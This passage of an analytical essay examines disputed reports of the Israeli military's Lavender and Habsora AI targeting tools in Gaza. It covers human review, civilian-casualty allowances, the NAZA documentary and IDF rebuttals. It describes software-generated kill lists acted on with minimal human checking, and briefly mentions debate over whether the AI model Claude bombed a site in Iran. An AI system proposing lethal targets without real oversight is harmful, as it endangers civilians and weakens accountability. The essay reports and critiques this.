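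Her other answer was that automation is a tool of managerial control. She took the idea from the historian David Noble, whom her fellow panellist Kevin Baker had cited in an article. Noble studied how managers in industry used automation to take discretion away from workers. Goodfriend argued that automation does the same in an army by moving decisions from many analysts to a few people who oversee the system. She recalled that in the 2010s Israeli intelligence chiefs hoped automated systems would soon do 80 percent of analysts' tasks. The commander of Unit 8200 had a similar aim. Abraham's second investigation, also in Progressive Hub's *Israel Is Using AI to Direct Its Bombing Terror Campaign*, quotes the commander's book on the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets.

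The officers' testimony only partly supports her argument. Senior commanders came to control the rules, which left officers like B. with little to judge. But junior officers could still choose whom to track, as the one who added about 1,200 names did. Some of them gained more power over individual lives than an analyst with a paper file would have had.

Ben Daniel argues that the software also made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. This helps explain why the army kept producing targets even though the prime minister reportedly did not care about them. The air force could have levelled neighbourhoods without a list of targets, but having one let officers approve each strike under the army's own procedures. Ben Daniel also says that the killing could not have reached this scale without AI. That claim is stronger than Goodfriend's and harder to establish,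 because nobody can know what the army would have done without the software.

Neustein (2026), a defender of Israel, also plays down the technology but holds the outside world responsible. *Global demand for Israel to finish the Gaza war* calls automation a "mechanical necessity" forced on a small country by demands for a quick end to the fighting. But Netanyahu reportedly asked for more than three times as many strikes about 48 hours into the war, so the pressure for speed was already coming from inside the cabinet. Outside pressure also cannot explain why the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant.

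The objection that Baker, a historian of computing, made at the Boston Review panel is more difficult for Goodfriend, because he shares most of her politics. He said that criticism of military technology tends to locate "all of the action within the technology itself". He was struck by the complete indifference to civilian casualties in the wars in Gaza and Iran, and thought that such casualties follow directly from fighting in dense cities, whatever tools an army has. Systems may hit the requested target precisely, but who requested it, and why, are political questions. He complained that early in the Iran war, people discussed whether the AI model Claude had bombed a site instead of whether the war was legal or moral.

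The objection applies to some of what Goodfriend said that day. In her opening remarks, she discussed the error rates of translation and image-recognition tools, and an army could correct those errors and still bomb family homes. The objection is weaker against her argument about control, which is about politics. The pilots who signed the refusal letter after the Shehadeh strike could embarrass the government because the air force needed people like them. If automation means a campaign requires fewer people's agreement, fewer people can obstruct it by refusing.

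## How the Israeli military and other critics dispute the account

The IDF has replied to +972 Magazine, the Guardian and the directors of *NAZA*, but not to Goodfriend. Its replies still matter to her argument because she takes most of her figures from Abraham's sources. Kevin Baker criticized her own work at the Boston Review panel, and the economist Shir Hever did so in writing three months before the war.

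### What Lavender is

The IDF (2024) published a statement of its position on 18 June 2024 and last updated it on 19 October 2026. It describes Lavender as "a general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups in Gaza. It says analysts may not treat a person's inclusion in the database as sufficient proof that he is a militant. In the IDF's description, Habsora has a more active role, combining data from separate sources and suggesting buildings or other objects for an analyst to investigate. The IDF calls it "completely false" that either tool selects targets autonomously.

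Noah Sylvia, a research fellow at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, doubted early reports that Habsora produced finished targets with casualty estimates. In RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, written before the Lavender investigation appeared, he gave technical reasons for his doubt. Such software would have to take in many kinds of data, judge the reliability of each item, match it with existing records and predict civilian deaths, which Sylvia thought would put it far ahead of anything other militaries had deployed. Commanders would also hesitate to trust a system that gave no reasons, and having several people check each result would take up much of the time saved. He thought it more likely that software picked out patterns and people created the targets.

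By mid-2024 he was more worried about how the IDF used its tools than sceptical about what they could do. In RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, he wrote that the Lavender reports had challenged many assumptions, though outsiders could not verify the reports without access to the systems. Even if the tools only found correlations in intelligence data, analysts would need to know how the tools linked people and how reliable the links were. He doubted that people were thoroughly analysing each target, given how many were struck. He concluded that the IDF had used AI to expand and speed up its targeting rather than refine it.

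The IDF calls Lavender a database, but a database can hold a score for every person in it, and an officer can sort the list by score. In its statement, the IDF neither confirms nor denies that Lavender rates people. Its denial that Lavender is a list of confirmed militants is compatible with +972's account, in which the software rates nearly everyone in Gaza and officers choose the cut-off. The Unit 8200 presentation that Human Rights Watch examined described software that inferred who resembled known militants. That goes beyond cross-referencing, although that software may have been a related tool rather than Lavender itself.

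The IDF's public descriptions have also varied. Brumfiel (2023), in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, reported for NPR that the military said it was using AI to select many targets in real time. In October 2026 the IDF said that AI had "never independently selected targets". Both statements can be true if software proposes a target and a person approves it, which is roughly what the officers Abraham interviewed described.

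In *Expedient or Reckless?*, an April 2024 article, the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott reconciled the two accounts. He thought the IDF was describing what the tools were designed to do and how targeting was supposed to work, while the officers were describing what happened in the first weeks of the war. On his reading, the two sides mostly agree about the software but disagree about the people checking its results.

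### Whether human review was real

The IDF says a trained analyst must independently examine the basis of every suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target before an operational commander decides whether to strike. But the officers Abraham interviewed said the army let them act on Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence.

The IDF's statement sets out rules but gives no figures for how long checks took or how often analysts rejected a suggestion. It also refers to the regulations "in force", so it is unclear whether officers followed the same ones in October 2023.

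The dispute revived in September 2026, when the film *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, premiered at the Venice film festival. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) say they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers, and hid their identities because the soldiers feared retaliation. One officer described hundreds of cases in which he knew that a family was at home, going about its normal life, and approved the bombing anyway. The directors had already published some of the soldiers' testimony in +972, Local Call and the Guardian, so adding all 24 to the sources of the earlier investigations would count some people twice.

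The IDF replied the day after the premiere that nobody could verify whether the interviewees had served in the army, or in what role. On 24 September, a military official said in i24NEWS's *IDF: ‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026) that targeting had seven stages and that all the interviewees had worked in the first, with no access to the rest. An analyst might therefore remember a high early estimate of civilian deaths and assume the strike went ahead on that basis, when planners might since have changed the weapon or the timing, or learned that residents had left.

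This is a serious objection to any single casualty estimate in the film. But two weeks earlier the IDF had said it could not tell whether the witnesses had served at all, so it is hard to see how the official knew where all of them had worked. The official had not seen the whole film and relied on viewers' accounts, press coverage and the directors' public statements. By 1 October the IDF had softened the claim; Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film*, quotes it as saying that the interviewees "usually" described only the initial stages.

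Abraham's earlier sources also spoke about later stages, as a comparison with the official's list shows:

| Stage described by the IDF official | What Abraham's officers said about junior militants |
|---|---|
| 1. Analysts gather and cross-check intelligence | Lavender supplied the names |
| 2. A separate intelligence officer verifies the material | Officers checked that the target was a man, in one officer's case in about 20 seconds |
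| 3. Planners choose the weapon and timing | The army used unguided bombs to save expensive ones |
| 4. Legal advisers review the plan | Little detail |
| 5. Commanders weigh civilian harm against military advantage | The army fixed an allowance of up to 15 or 20 deaths in advance |
| 6. Staff check new information before the strike | In one case the target had left hours before the bombing |
| 7. A separate unit assesses the result | The army skipped this step |

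Some officers may have been repeating what colleagues told them. But A. served in a target operations room, so he had seen more than preliminary analysis. The IDF says its assessments at the last stage have led to reviews of hundreds of incidents. That could be true even if the army didn't assess most strikes on junior militants.

The IDF also complained, according to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026), that the film cites no military orders or records and gives no dates, places or casualty figures for the strikes it describes. This complaint has less force against the written investigations, since Abraham, for example, named and dated the Nofal strike and quoted a paramedic who was there. The IDF added that the directors refused it a copy and gave it no chance to answer the allegations before release. The directors later decided to make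 the film free to watch online from November, which addresses only the complaint about access.

Supporters of the army's account have their own 49-minute documentary, *Naza: The Real Story*, in which senior commanders and intelligence officers describe the war. These commanders and officers can speak about the later stages of targeting, but they are also defending decisions that they or their colleagues may be responsible for.

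The officers' testimony is thinnest on legal review. Sylvia first wrote that military lawyers had to approve every target, and later that they were unlikely to have examined every strike rigorously. Elliott estimated how much time they had, using an IDF announcement of 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. If ten lawyers were on duty at once, which he considered generous, each would have had about 17 minutes per target. The lower IDF count of 2,687 targets in five days would allow about 27 minutes.

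Elliott thought careful review was implausible at that pace. But 17 minutes is far longer than 20 seconds, and the army had prepared some of the targets before the war. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied under the article that armies do not need a lawyer to review every target, especially in a large war, and that scholars should treat unnamed sources with extreme caution.

Senior IDF officers had also debated whether the software's recommendations received enough scrutiny and how good AI-gathered intelligence was, according to a Washington Post investigation cited by The Jerusalem Post. Their debate suggests that the written procedure was not clearly working.

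### How many civilian deaths officers could accept

The IDF says its officers assess proportionality separately for each strike and "not categorically". Ben Kimon reports that the IDF, in its October 2026 reply, denied ever automatically authorising strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk, such as 20 for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander. The official who spoke to i24NEWS suggested that a witness had confused permission to kill a certain number of civilians with the number above which a more senior commander must approve the strike.

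A strike below the approved casualty limit can still be unlawful. Suppose a mid-ranking officer may approve strikes expected to kill up to 20 civilians. The officer could approve one expected to kill 12 without asking anyone, but it would be unlawful if the target were an almost empty storeroom. The dispute is partly about whether Israeli officers still weighed each strike below the limit, and A. told Abraham that they did not. RUSI points to an American precedent for such limits, the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" used in Iraq and Afghanistan.

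The best evidence from outside +972 is the New York Times investigation of 26 December 2024, for which reporters interviewed over 100 soldiers and officials. More than 25 of them had helped to choose and check targets. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024) summarises the findings. Immediately after the 7 October attack, the military let mid-ranking officers order strikes on many kinds of military target that risked killing up to 20 civilians. Officers could therefore bomb rank-and-file militants at home among relatives and neighbours, not only when they were alone outside. The military also removed its daily limit on the number of civilians that strikes could endanger.

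According to The Jerusalem Post's account of the same investigation, in previous wars with Hamas the army allowed strikes only when it expected no civilian deaths, though officers could sometimes risk up to five and, rarely, ten.

The Times also found that the high command had approved a few strikes knowing that they endangered as many as 100 civilians. Officers often estimated the danger with a crude statistical model based mainly on mobile phone use instead of watching the building. From November 2023 the military tightened its rules and halved the number of civilians that officers could endanger in a strike on a low-level target, but the rules remained much looser than before the war.

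The military acknowledged to the Times that it had changed its rules of engagement after 7 October, but insisted that its forces had acted lawfully. Its acknowledgement does not confirm the figure of 20. JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* describes the Times report as confirming and deepening +972's work. The Times and Abraham may have shared some anonymous sources, but Abraham had at most 13 in his two investigations, so most of the Times's interviewees must have been other people.

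The Times findings fit the IDF's explanation that the figure was a level of authority. That explanation does not remove the concern, because the army let mid-ranking officers decide to risk 20 lives, and without a daily limit they no longer had to ration such strikes.

Casualty records are consistent with this. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* quotes the Times's use of data from the London group, which monitors civilian harm. Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, for a total of at least 2,040 deaths. That was almost five times as many such strikes as it had recorded in any comparable period elsewhere. The data do not show how many deaths officers expected when they approved the strikes.

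The largest figure in the dispute is much less certain. A witness in *NAZA* said the army had approved a strike that risked 500 civilian deaths. The IDF denied ever planning or approving a strike expected to kill "anything close to that number". The figure is well above the 100 that the Times reported and the roughly 300 in Abraham's earlier investigation. Goodfriend's argument does not depend on it.

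### Whether AI increased the killing

The changes the Times described did not require AI. An order allowing 20 deaths per strike makes a campaign deadlier whether people or software compile the target list, and an air force can level a neighbourhood without any list. According to Common Dreams' account of the investigation, the air force "raced through" a database of vetted militants and military sites, then pressed the military to find thousands more targets quickly.

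Shir Hever made a similar argument before the war in *How AI can be used to legitimize Israeli apartheid*. He wrote that Israel did not need AI to kill Palestinian civilians, but needed it to justify the killing and avoid accountability. He wrote this before the reports on Habsora and Lavender, so he did not consider whether target lists might affect how many people an army can kill.

The IDF defends the tools as a military necessity. Its 2024 statement says that Hamas has tens of thousands of militants and hides them among civilians, which leaves analysts with more information than they can process efficiently by hand. The IDF told the Washington Post, in a report carried by the NZ Herald, that the tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made the process more accurate. It has not backed this up with a published comparison of strikes planned with and without the software. Human Rights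 Watch found that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

Even if the necessity defence is correct, it supports part of Goodfriend's case. If analysts could not have handled the information without software, the software let them produce more targets. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the Washington Post that this acceleration, combined with looser casualty limits and questions about accuracy, led to more deaths.

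Ben Daniel went further in November 2026, arguing that the killing could not have reached this scale without AI. He said the killing of suspected junior militants along with their families, in particular, "was possible only through the massive use of AI".

His argument is most persuasive for these strikes on homes. Analysts who could investigate only a few dozen human targets before the war could not have matched tens of thousands of men to houses in a few weeks by the same methods. The argument is harder to extend to all the destruction in Gaza. Ben Daniel cites a UN satellite analysis that found about 193,000 buildings, roughly 78 percent of the total, damaged or destroyed by July 2025. Ground troops demolished many of the buildings with explosives and bulldozers, and they didn't need a list of suspected militants to do so.

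By February 2026, Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 people killed and 171,000 wounded. Israeli officials routinely disputed the ministry's figures during the fighting, but in January 2026 military officials reportedly accepted a total of around 70,000 dead. This did not mean they agreed that most of the dead were civilians. The ministry does not separate civilians from combatants, and Ben Daniel reports that the army's deputy chief of staff called all of the dead "terrorists".

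JTA gives an estimate of more than 15,000 deaths in the first two months. That is about a fifth of the total by February 2026, in about a fourteenth of the time, so the period Abraham's officers described was unusually deadly. But about four-fifths of the deaths came later, and his sources said that by April 2024 the army had stopped producing junior targets in bulk for strikes on homes. Lavender's reported use in the opening weeks therefore cannot explain most of the total, although other software may have contributed to later strikes.

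### The criticism of Goodfriend's own sources

Hever also criticised Goodfriend by name in *How AI can be used to legitimize Israeli Apartheid*, which Mondoweiss published in July 2023 and Truthout also published. He wrote that she had warned in +972 about the Israeli military's use of AI, but that "her only source for this claim is the Israeli military itself". Hever worried that opponents of the arms trade were repeating its advertising. His example was Legion-X, a drone swarm that the Israeli company Elbit marketed as "AI-driven", although he said it had fewer AI features than a self-driving car.

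The interviews she published from 2024 onwards partly address his objection. Isaac, David and Alon were reservists rather than spokesmen, and they had no technology to sell. Isaac described using the algorithmic lists himself, and David criticised his own unit's standards. But none of them measured how many targets the software produced or how often it was wrong. Goodfriend still relies on Kochavi and "Colonel Yoav", who were promoting the software, for the claim that it did a year's work in a day.
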